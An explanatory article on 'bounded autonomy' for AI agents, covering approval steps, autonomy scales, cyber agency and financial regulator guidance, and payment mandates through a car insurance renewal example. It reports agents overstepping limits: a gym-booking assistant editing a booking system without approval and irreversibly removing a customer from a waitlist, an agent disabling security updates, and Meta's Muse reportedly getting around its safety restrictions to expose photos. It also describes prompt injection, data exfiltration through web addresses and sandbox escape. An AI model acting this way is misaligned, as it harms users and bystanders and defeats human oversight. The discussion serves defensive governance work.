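# Bounded autonomy: limiting what AI agents may do without human approval

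## What bounded autonomy means

Bounded autonomy means letting an artificial intelligence (AI) agent act for a person or an organisation only within limits that people set. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, accounts or payments. A system that buys car insurance for someone is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only answers a question about it is not. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on legal liability from the think tank Interface, similarly defines agents as systems that plan and carry out a sequence of actions for users without continuous supervision.

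Writers use "bounded" to mean different kinds of limit. Some mean that the agent must ask before it does anything important. Others mean that the agent may act freely within preset rules and must ask only when a case falls outside them. Much of the debate over rules for AI agents is about which of these arrangements to require, and for what.

### An example: renewing car insurance

Suppose a motorist's car insurance runs out at the end of the month and her insurer has offered to renew it for £640. She tells a personal AI agent, one that acts for an individual consumer, to sort out the insurance. The agent can read her email, open insurers' websites, fill in forms and pay with a stored card. It has to collect quotes, compare the cover, declare facts such as her annual mileage and past claims, accept a contract, pay for it, and cancel the old policy so that she does not pay twice. A mistake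 in collecting quotes does her very little harm, but a wrong mileage on the application, or a cancellation that takes effect a day before the new policy starts, could leave her driving without valid cover.

The motorist is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The provider is the company that supplies the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own service, here perhaps a price-comparison site that offers the agent inside its app. One company can be both provider and deployer, as when the motorist uses an agent directly from the firm that built it. Interface distinguishes only developers and users, which is simpler but blurs the difference between the firm that built the agent and the comparison site that chose to let it handle payments.

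The term "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Governing the autonomous enterprise*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, explains that this law distinguishes actual authority, which is what the principal has permitted, from apparent authority, which is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do. That belief can bind a company to a deal it never authorised. The motorist could face a similar problem. She may have told the agent to spend no more than £700, but the insurer sees only a completed application and a working card. Thoughtworks is writing about businesses, and how far courts would apply the rule to a consumer's software is a separate question.

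### The strict sense and the loose sense

In its strict sense, bounded autonomy means that an agent must stop before each consequential action until a person accepts or rejects what it proposes to do. This stop is called an approval step. The motorist's insurance renewal has at least three such actions: submitting the declaration, buying the new policy and cancelling the old one. The agent collects quotes without asking, then shows her the completed application and waits. She changes the mileage from 8,000 to 11,000 and accepts. The agent waits again before it pays £590 for the policy, and once more before it cancels the old one. If she is on a long flight, the agent can't proceed until she responds, and the old policy gets closer to its end date.

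In the loose sense of bounded autonomy, the agent acts freely within limits set before it starts. The motorist might allow it to spend up to £700, only on comprehensive cover from a list of insurers she trusts, with an excess (the part of any claim that she pays herself) of no more than £300. Her permission might expire at the end of the month. If the agent finds a policy for £590 that meets these conditions, it applies, pays, cancels the old policy and sends her a receipt. If the cheapest suitable policy costs £730, or the form has a question about a medical condition the agent has no record of, it stops and hands the case to her, which is called escalation.

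The wrong mileage can still reach the insurer if the motorist approves the form without reading it, or, under pre-set limits, if nobody thought to write a limit about declarations. A £520 policy that requires her to fit a tracking device in the car would also meet every condition listed above, though she might well have refused it if she had seen it.

Companies often treat the two as stages. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company Basware, describes three levels of autonomy. An agent begins as an "Advisor", which makes recommendations while a person decides. It may then become a "Collaborator", which acts within agreed thresholds while a person reviews the exceptions, and later an "Operator", which works independently within tested limits. It must earn each level separately for each process and can lose it again. On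 this view, the agent's record under approval justifies the wider limits. Advocates of permanent approval for serious actions would disagree, because they think approval is still needed after an agent has done well for a while.

### In, on and out of the loop

Older terms describe a person's role while the machine runs. *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), a chapter on military systems by the human-factors researcher Schraagen, uses "human in the loop" when a person must give informed approval for each possible action and "human on the loop" when a person can step in if the system fails or malfunctions. A human "out of the loop" has no control after the system starts.

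The motorist is in the loop when the agent waits for her to accept the payment. She is on the loop when she follows a live list of the agent's actions and has a stop button, and out of the loop when the agent completes the renewal while she sleeps. The strict sense of bounded autonomy therefore requires a human in the loop for every consequential action. The loose sense allows all three positions. The motorist may be watching or asleep while the agent works inside its limits, and she enters the loop when it escalates a case to her.

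Schraagen's main claim is that a person can be out of the loop and still be in control. His example is the Harpy, a munition that flies a search pattern and dives into any radar that matches its criteria. Nobody intervenes after launch, but people have already tested the weapon and chosen its criteria and search area. Eggert, in the same book, objects that control before activation hardly shows that control afterwards is unnecessary, because the machine still selects the individual target later, perhaps for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Schraagen answers that a weapon that departs from its constraints has not been properly tested, and that commanders should not use it. This is a fair answer for a machine that looks for one kind of signal, but it is weaker for an agent that has to read free text on strangers' websites, because, as Schraagen himself warns, conditions in testing are often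 unlike the conditions of use.

### Five levels of autonomy

Finer scales exist. The one that now has most influence on discussion of AI agents comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who measure an agent's autonomy by how far its developers have designed it to work without the user taking part. The important word is "designed". A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a rather limited one can run unattended on a simple task. To bring this out, Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools, the computer and the request the same (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and change only the role of the user. The insurance renewal would run like this:

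| Level | User's role | The renewal at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The motorist runs the search herself. The agent summarises a policy when she asks, or suggests a step and waits for her approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work. The agent collects quotes while she writes up her claims history, and she can take over its part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences, such as a lower premium or a lower excess. She can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
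| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the policy and completes the form. It contacts her only when it cannot proceed, needs a password or wants her to sign off a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. She can read its log and switch it off. |

"Agent proposes, human approves" best fits level 4, where the user signs off on consequential actions and the agent does the rest. But it also describes part of level 1, where the agent carries out its suggestions only after the user approves them. The levels differ in who does the planning and how much the user is asked to approve. A level 1 user directs the work and sees every suggestion, while a level 4 user may see one finished proposal after the agent has made a long chain of choices alone. Anyone who calls for human approval of an agent's actions needs to specify which of these they want.

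The loose sense also fits level 4. Feng and colleagues let the level 4 user list in advance the actions that need approval, and their level 4 agent turns to the user when it meets a problem it cannot resolve. An agent that escalates whatever falls outside its limits behaves the same way. It does not belong at level 5, because a level 5 agent has no means of asking and responds to an obstacle by trying more solutions or changing its approach to avoid it. If the motorist's card declined a payment above £700, a level 4 agent would go back to her, while a level 5 agent would look for another way to get the car insured.

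The scale also doesn't measure how much an agent is able to do, which the loose sense depends on. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with fewer tools has less agency. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A spending cap or a short list of permitted insurers narrows what an agent can do, so it reduces agency in their terms but may leave the level of autonomy unchanged. Two level 4 agents could differ enormously in the damage they can cause. A higher level also doesn't always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can set an agent to earning money with one simple approval, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

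Autonomy scales sometimes use the same label for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is an AI with a fairly low level of autonomy, while in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user and the agent leads. The meanings of "operator" differ even more, from the most independent kind of agent in the Basware executive's ladder to a user who keeps charge of everything in Feng and colleagues' scale. Interface has its own five levels, which it ties to who should pay for harm. The UK's Mills Review of AI in retail financial services uses Feng and colleagues' scale, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

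### Where the idea and the phrase come from

Graduated control of machines is much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Engineers at the time were working on supervisory control, in which a computer makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes. This is close to the loose sense of bounded autonomy.

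*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces scales of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels to the present. Parasuraman and colleagues refined the ten-level scale into a model of types as well as levels of automation, which separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. This distinction suits the insurance task, since the motorist may be happy to let the agent gather and compare all the quotes but still want to make the choice herself. The car industry later adopted its own levels of driving automation, which regulators and manufacturers now use. For agents, ARC adopts the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues.

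Schraagen separately introduces the phrase "bounded autonomy" by analogy with bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for the way people reason. Simon held that the human mind is very small compared with the problems it has to solve, so people build simplified models of their situation and settle for a choice that is good enough. Schraagen argues that machines likewise have only bounded autonomy. Full autonomy would require a system to keep functioning in its environment, perform without help, and set its own goals. Actual systems do this only to a very limited degree, and only within simplified models of the world.

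The analogy covers only part of what people now mean by the term. Simon's bounds are natural limits of the mind, whereas a £700 spending cap is a rule someone chose. Rules for agents govern what an agent is permitted to do, and an agent may be poor at judging whether two policies give the same cover yet still have full permission to buy either. Limits on ability also recede as machines improve, but a cap stays the same unless someone changes it.

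Schraagen goes on to discuss permission. He separates "mission autonomy", in which humans decide what a system should do and within which constraints, from "platform autonomy", the system's freedom to act inside those constraints. The AI may help to draw up a plan, which a commander adjusts or approves and the machine then carries out. This combines elements of the strict and loose senses, because a person approves the plan as a whole but not each action. The motorist would do the same if she approved the instruction "buy the cheapest equivalent policy from these five insurers and then cancel the old one".

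Software companies mostly use the phrase in the loose sense, often while arguing against constant approval. In the blog post *Bounded Autonomy*, Van Schalkwyk, chief executive of the software firm XMPro, responds to a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues that argues against developing fully autonomous agents. He calls the choice between full autonomy and human control a false dichotomy and offers bounded autonomy as a middle way. The title of Extreme Networks' *Beyond Human in the Loop* contrasts the phrase with the older "human in the loop". Zenity, another vendor, predicts that "human oversight" will come to mean bounded autonomy together with accountable humans, but it would keep mandatory approval for actions that are irreversible, regulated, high-impact or binding on outsiders. These firms sell to companies that want more automation, so they may have a commercial reason to favor the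 term. In research, Sarkar's *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) also uses the phrase in the loose sense, for an agent that must either act or defer to a person, and proposes a way to test how well the agent chooses.

Web and news searches up to October 2026 did not find the phrase "bounded autonomy" in any regulator's own text. It may still appear in a long official paper, because such searches reach excerpts more reliably than whole documents. But there is currently no basis for attributing the phrase to a regulator, and the wording of Zenity's forecast about oversight is a vendor's. Official texts tend to use other terms for related ideas, such as "human in the loop", "checkpoints" and "levels of autonomy".

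Four positions on how to govern agents draw on these ideas. The first requires a person to approve or reject each consequential action before the agent takes it. The second has people set limits in advance and lets the agent act within them, escalating exceptions to a person. The third allows any level of autonomy but holds the organisations behind the agent responsible for what it does. The fourth would reserve certain decisions for people by law, however capable the agent is.

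## The case for approving each consequential action

Supporters of approval for each consequential action care most that a person reviews the action before it happens, because some mistakes can't be fixed later. Someone who reads a log the next morning can correct a calendar entry, but may have no way to recover a payment or recall an email. The motorist in the car insurance example can't do anything afterwards about a day without cover.

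### Why the agent should ask first

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an ABC News report of the kind of mistake that supporters of approval want to prevent. An AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user made changes in the gym's booking system, without approval, to reserve classes outside the period the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. If the assistant had had to ask the user before taking a stranger off the list, the user would probably have said no. This assumes that the assistant would have recognised the removal as something to ask about, rather than treating it as an ordinary part of making a booking.

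Approval also lets the principal check that the agent is about to do what they want. People give agents short instructions, and "sort out the insurance" doesn't specify the excess, the mileage or whether the motorist would accept a tracking device. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies call misread human intent a common risk. They also describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots, which its owner would not have chosen. An approval step turns the motorist's general wish into consent to a particular policy at a particular price. If she later disputes the purchase, both sides can check what she accepted. Supporters say this improves accountability, though a company could also use her approval to blame her for a bad policy.

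The remaining argument is about security. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. NVIDIA, the chip company, calls manual approval the most common way to manage this risk in coding agents, which write and run software. With approval required, an attacker who has misled the agent must also get the harmful action past a person. The motorist, who has not read the hidden instructions, may well notice that the £590 is going to a company she has never heard of.

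Meta has turned this argument into a test, the Agents Rule of Two, based on three properties: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Meta says an agent should have at most two of these within one session until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". The insurance agent has all three, because it reads insurers' websites, can open the motorist's inbox and can submit forms and pay. The rule therefore supports approval for an agent like hers, but allows some other check if one proves reliable.

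### What happens in an approval step

An approval step has five stages: the agent proposes an action, the software shows it to a person, the person decides, the system carries out what the person approved, and the system records what happened. The step can fail at any stage and still look like approval from the outside, as the motorist's £590 purchase illustrates.

The proposal has to describe the complete action, including the insurer, the price, the cover, the start date, the facts declared on the form and the card to charge. If it says only "buy a suitable policy", the agent will make the important choices after the motorist has approved it. The agent also has to be made to stop for approval by something other than its own good behaviour. An instruction to "ask before you pay" works only if the agent remembers and obeys it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that on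 long tasks an agent may lose important constraints when the software compresses its context window (the text it can consider at one time), according to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC advises organisations to repeat critical instructions and back them with technical controls. For a purchase, a developer could keep the card details away from the agent and have a separate program make the payment after the motorist accepts.

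The software then shows the motorist the proposal. It should build this display from the request that will go to the insurer, because the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as the form. An attacker who controls the agent can also make it describe a harmful action as harmless. If the screen shows only "Renew car insurance, £590", she cannot see that the form gives her mileage as 8,000, but if it shows the whole contract, she probably won't read it. Designers have to choose the few facts that might change her mind, and they will sometimes choose the wrong ones.

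At the decision stage she accepts, rejects or edits the proposal. The system has to treat silence as a refusal, or the agent could buy the policy while she is on a plane. It also has to verify who is answering. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to a company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to. An approval request would not help if it went back to the insider, so the approver must be someone with authority over that action.

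Execution is the easiest stage to overlook. Between the motorist's acceptance and the payment, the insurer's site may raise the price to £615, or the agent may read a malicious page and change the payee. If she approved the general task of buying insurance, either change goes through with her apparent consent, whereas approval of one exact request would require the system to ask her again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar weakness in software permissions. Some systems check an agent's permissions only at start-up, and an attacker can later exploit what the agencies call a stale "allow" decision. In their example, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. Because the agent keeps relying on its earlier authorisations, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request,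 and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The same remedy works for approvals. The system saves the request that the motorist accepted, sends it unaltered, and cancels the approval after one use or a short time. If the price, the payee or a declared fact changes, the system asks her again. This interrupts her more often, particularly on websites where prices change frequently.

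The record should contain the proposal, what the motorist saw, her answer and what the system sent. Without it, she can't show that she agreed to £590 and not £615, and the provider can't tell which stage went wrong. An ordinary activity log may not be enough. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a company's procurement agent and gains the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Linking each payment in the log to a named person's decision would make payments that no person had approved much easier to spot, provided the agent can't edit the log.

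### What the cyber agencies recommend

The NCSC published its interim guidance, "Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI", as a blog post on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wrote the interim guidance after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised, and after the UK's AI Security Institute reported on one of them. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, notes that the institute identified human review, along with good security practice, as critical to limiting the damage in its test case.

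The NCSC mainly addresses organisations that build environments for agents with a good deal of autonomy. It tells them to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept. As Turner reports, it then sorts deployments by whether people are in, on or out of the loop.

The NCSC advises organisations to make clear in an agent's instructions what it may do and when it must stop and seek human approval. If a list of permitted sites can't control an agent's internet access well enough, the NCSC says the organisation can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program, and require manual approval for communications outside agreed boundaries. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight together with technically enforced limits, named people responsible for the agent's activity, and real-time monitoring. This advice is weaker than bounded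 autonomy in the strict sense, because the oversight can be a person who watches and intervenes, and each organisation decides which actions need approval.

Most of the NCSC's other controls limit what an agent can reach. Agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts the files, programs and networks available to them. The NCSC sets out four levels of network access, which the consultant Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. At level 1 the agent can use the whole internet. At level 2 it can reach only approved destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs its AI model. At level 4 it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox. Each agent should also have its own identity and only the permissions it needs for its task, with login credentials that last as short a time as possible.

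The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as stopping the program. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to supervise, before letting agents work at night or at weekends.

These controls matter to anyone who relies on approval, because an approval step protects only against actions that pass through it. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls and escape a sandbox. An agent that found another way to send a payment could skip the motorist's approval screen. The NCSC therefore advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of how they are set up.

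The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced the joint guidance earlier, on 1 May 2026. CISA and the US National Security Agency wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its wording is more restrictive than that of the NCSC's August advice. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In its August advice, the NCSC accepts that some agents will work in live systems with little or no human intervention, and asks for stronger safeguards as the possible harm grows.

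An organisation that fully followed the joint guidance would have few consequential actions left to approve, but the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk work. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they recommend "consensus controls", under which several agents must agree before one of them acts, and would add a human in the loop for higher-risk systems. They therefore don't treat agreement among agents as enough for those systems. This gives the case for approval some official support, although neither document makes approval a general rule for every consequential action.

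### Muse, an agent that asks before it buys

Meta built its personal AI agent, Muse, around user approval. It launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in the UK that November, and lists renewing car insurance among its uses. In *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Meta says that before Muse does anything like sending an email or buying something, it shows the user exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval. Meta also says that each approval covers only what the user approved, and that Muse keeps a full record of what it has done, what it plans to do and every permission the user has given.

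As a second check, Meta uses a separate "security agent" to compare Muse's actions, and the information Muse sends out, with the permissions the user has granted. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), its announcement for the American launch, Meta calls this agent the Sentinel and says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. If it works as Meta describes, it deals with one of the weaknesses above, because Muse does not make the final decision on whether to stop. It could also stop an action that the user would have approved without much thought. But the Sentinel is itself an AI agent and may make mistakes. Because it checks actions against permissions, it may also let through an unwise purchase that the user has clearly authorised.

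Muse can pay through Link, a payment service from Stripe, which generates a one-time-use card to hide the user's real card details. This should prevent a second charge after a single approval, but it would not by itself prevent a first charge for the wrong amount.

The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that Muse cannot make a purchase or send an email without the user's approval. Meta's own wording is looser, requiring approval for every purchase but letting the user allow Muse to take steps in other tasks without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. Meta does not say whether sending email is one of these tasks. Muse would have to ask the motorist before it bought the new policy, but she might have given it standing permission to submit the declaration or cancel the old policy. Muse therefore follows the strict sense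 of bounded autonomy for purchases and, if the user wishes, something closer to the loose sense for other tasks.

Reuters also saw some evidence of trouble in practice, in internal posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse around the time of its American launch. BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments* retells one case in which a user asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it reportedly got around its safety restrictions and exposed the user's personal iCloud photos. The Paypers describes another in which Muse delivered a message containing random bank account balances. Most of the problems in that later reporting apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed, and two UK regulators held discussions with Meta before the British launch. Still, a user asking about toys would hardly expect an approval request, and an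 approval step for purchases might never have been triggered. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that nobody could guarantee Muse would never make a mistake.

### The cost of asking

The main objection to approval is that it uses up the time and attention that an agent is supposed to save. NVIDIA observes that manual approval creates continuing friction for developers, who must keep returning to the application to review what a coding agent wants to do. Consumers would face the same problem, and an agent trying to buy concert tickets may lose them while it waits for an answer. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes its work hard for users to follow. An approval step would give users time to follow it, but would also remove much of the benefit of its speed.

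Waiting for approval can also be dangerous, most clearly in cyber defence, where an intruder gains time if a person must approve every attempt to block them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that organisations can't use AI in defence as freely as attackers use it, because a defensive action may break systems the business depends on. He expects the threat from AI-enabled attacks to grow while autonomous defence may struggle to keep up, ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports.

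The demand on people's attention may be the more serious problem. A person who answers one request a day can read it properly, but someone who answers fifty may start to accept them without looking, and the approval then protects very little. Some advice would produce many requests. In *Safety in building agents*, written when GPT-5 was its recommended model, OpenAI tells developers to keep approvals on for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to other software, so that users can confirm every operation, including those that only read data. For the insurance renewal, this could mean an approval request each time the agent reads a quote or an old email about the policy.

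Supporters reply that they want approval only for consequential actions. The motorist's agent may open a hundred web pages, but it needs to stop only for the declaration, the purchase and the cancellation, and approving all three might take her five minutes. Chismon's own answer for cyber defence is similar. The NCSC has outlined a way to estimate how risky each defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the least risky ones first. These are often tasks in which the AI advises a person and does not act on a system directly.

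The reply is convincing for purchases and cancellations, but it depends on someone sorting the actions correctly beforehand, and people disagree about where to draw the line. Even reading can do harm. Heaton points out that an agent that can see private information, read outside content and make outbound connections can leak what it reads. A malicious page can instruct it to put private data into the next web address it visits, so that what looks like fetching a page also sends the data out. Chismon calls for more research into how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

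OpenAI's advice to confirm both reads and writes makes more sense in this light, but few consumers would put up with it for long. A motorist who did might still not notice private data buried in a web address. For such leaks, Heaton prefers a list of approved destinations, which blocks connections to any others without asking anyone. Supporters of approval can accept this and keep their rule for purchases, but then they too need some limits that people set before the agent starts.

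## The case for limits set in advance

Supporters of limits set in advance want people to decide, before the agent starts, which tools it can use, what data it can see, how much it can spend and when its permission ends. People would then review only the cases that fall outside those limits. The main reason is speed. If an agent takes 300 steps in an hour and a person spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checking takes 100 minutes, longer than the work itself.

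Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic", according to *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a commentary otherwise critical of the Bank. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that approval of each action is "impossible by construction" when an agent plans, acts and remembers across a long task.

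Agents' speed does not make human approval impossible, since a developer can make an agent wait before every step, and supporters of approval want it only before consequential actions. Speed is a much stronger objection when an agent takes many such actions. A bank's fraud agent might block hundreds of payments a day, and each block could leave a customer unable to pay in a shop. A person who had to approve every block would either slow the bank's defences or stop reading the requests.

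### What people can fix beforehand

Besides setting a spending cap and an expiry date, the motorist could limit the agent's tools and data. She might let it open insurers' websites and submit forms but not send email, and let it see last year's policy but not the rest of her inbox.

These limits work even when nobody knows why the agent went wrong. A £700 cap blocks a £900 payment whether the agent misread the page, followed an attacker's hidden instructions or had a bug. An approval step relies on a person noticing that something is wrong, perhaps on a phone between meetings. The motorist can set the cap once, when she has time to think, and it applies even while she is asleep.

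People still need to hear about the exceptions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, proposes letting routine work proceed within a "declared envelope" and describes several ways for a case to reach a person. Developers can require review for actions they name beforehand, such as cancelling a policy. An agent can ask for help when it is unsure, for instance about a medical question on the form. The orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, can also request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs, such as when an agent has requested the same quote 400 times.

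In this design, an agent's request goes first to the orchestrator, which decides whether a person needs to see it. That spares people trivial questions, but the software can also dismiss a question that the motorist would have wanted to answer.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has built its advice on agents around limits of this kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's media and communications sectors, published version 1.0 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

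Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps. First, an organisation assesses the risks and limits the agent's powers. It then makes people accountable at critical points, applies technical controls throughout the agent's life, and uses transparency and training to help end users act responsibly. A price-comparison site that followed these steps would decide what its AI insurance agent could access before deciding where a person had to step in. It might give the agent no access to customers' bank accounts, then require a person to approve the cancellation of any existing policy.

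IMDA therefore combines the two senses of bounded autonomy. It wants organisations to set limits first and require human approval at the points that matter most, but lets each organisation decide which points those are. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, so a company that sets very generous limits breaks no rule of the framework. Organisations nevertheless remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from someone else.

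*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives more detail on how to choose the points for human oversight, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The options include approval, live monitoring, review of actions in batches, and oversight with the help of another AI system. It also recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent earns looser approval requirements through its record, as on the Basware executive's ladder.

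Giving an agent more freedom after a clean record has some appeal because it bases the decision on evidence, but that evidence is limited. If none of *n* independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. An agent that has completed 300 insurance renewals without a mistake might therefore still fail once in every hundred. That rate may be fine for collecting quotes, but it is poor for cancellations that could leave drivers uninsured. The provider may also have replaced the underlying model since the record was built, so the record may not reflect how the agent performs now.

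Hong Kong's securities regulator takes a similar position, according to HK01's Chinese-language report *代理型AI席捲金融業*. It wants firms to define clearly which data an AI application may use and which actions it may take, and to be able to monitor it and intervene effectively. It expects controls to match the application's permissions and possible impact, and does not require a person to approve every output or action.

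### Financial regulators and the Mills Review

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published 12 proposed "sound practices" for AI on 10 June 2026. In its announcement, the FSB (2026) strongly encourages the boards and senior managers of financial institutions to consult these practices when deciding on strategy, technology and risk. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB warned that more autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system and noted that firms already use agents for fraud detection and customer service.

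Human oversight is one of the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) groups it with risk assessment, choice of model, data governance, explainability and performance management, as practices for managing an AI system over its life. Four broader practices come before these. According to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, they inform a firm's decisions on whether, how and at what scale to adopt AI, and the first is for the board and senior management to align AI with the firm's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take.

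The FSB therefore expects a firm to make important decisions about AI before any employee sees an approval request. A bank's board might decide that agents may refund customers up to £50 but may not move money between accounts. An employee who later reviews a £60 refund applies the board's limit and does not have to work out from scratch how much risk the bank should take.

The practices are still proposals, and Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) explains that the FSB did not intend them to create new international standards. But the law firm expects them to influence how national regulators supervise banks.

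The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA published on 6 July, draws on a consumer survey, consumer focus groups and responses to an engagement paper that was open for about four weeks in January and February 2026.

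Mills sets out an "autonomy spectrum". TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises this as people moving from doing tasks themselves towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes as AI takes on more of the work. Mills expects AI to do a greater share of the work in financial services by 2030. In *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the FCA likewise expects AI to recommend actions, start transactions and "execute decisions within agreed parameters". This is close to the loose sense of bounded autonomy, although it is a forecast of what firms and consumers will do, not a recommendation.

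Consumers may be less ready than the forecast implies. The FCA's research for the review suggests that about 11 million UK adults, one in five, would probably use AI that pursues pre-set goals on its own, but consumers had concerns about trust and control, Retail Banker International reports. In a separate Censuswide poll of 2,000 British adults, 27% preferred AI to prepare things and wait for approval, and 23% would let it carry out routine tasks while they controlled the more important ones. Another 34% were uncomfortable with any AI control, according to TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*. The two surveys asked different questions, and the preferences people predicted or described may change after they have used an agent for a few months.

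The FCA is now acting on six of the review's seven recommendations. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that it plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Delegated authority is the part closest to pre-set limits, because a bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs a way to check what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

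### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is one way to give the bank that information. It is a signed digital record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and it lets a seller or payment company check the authorisation and see whether anyone has altered it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, uses two linked mandates, a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate for the payment. According to AP2's documentation, working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance for secure sign-in, are continuing work on the standard.

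AP2 supports purchases whether the user is present or absent. If the motorist is present, the agent assembles the purchase, the insurer produces a checkout with the final details, and she approves that exact checkout. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide to version 0.2 of the protocol, the agent then sends the signed Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds her payment details. If the mandate passes its checks, that company gives the agent a payment credential for the purchase. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the insurer, which confirms that the checkout matches the one it created and takes the money. The insurer and the motorist can both use the resulting receipts as evidence in a later dispute.

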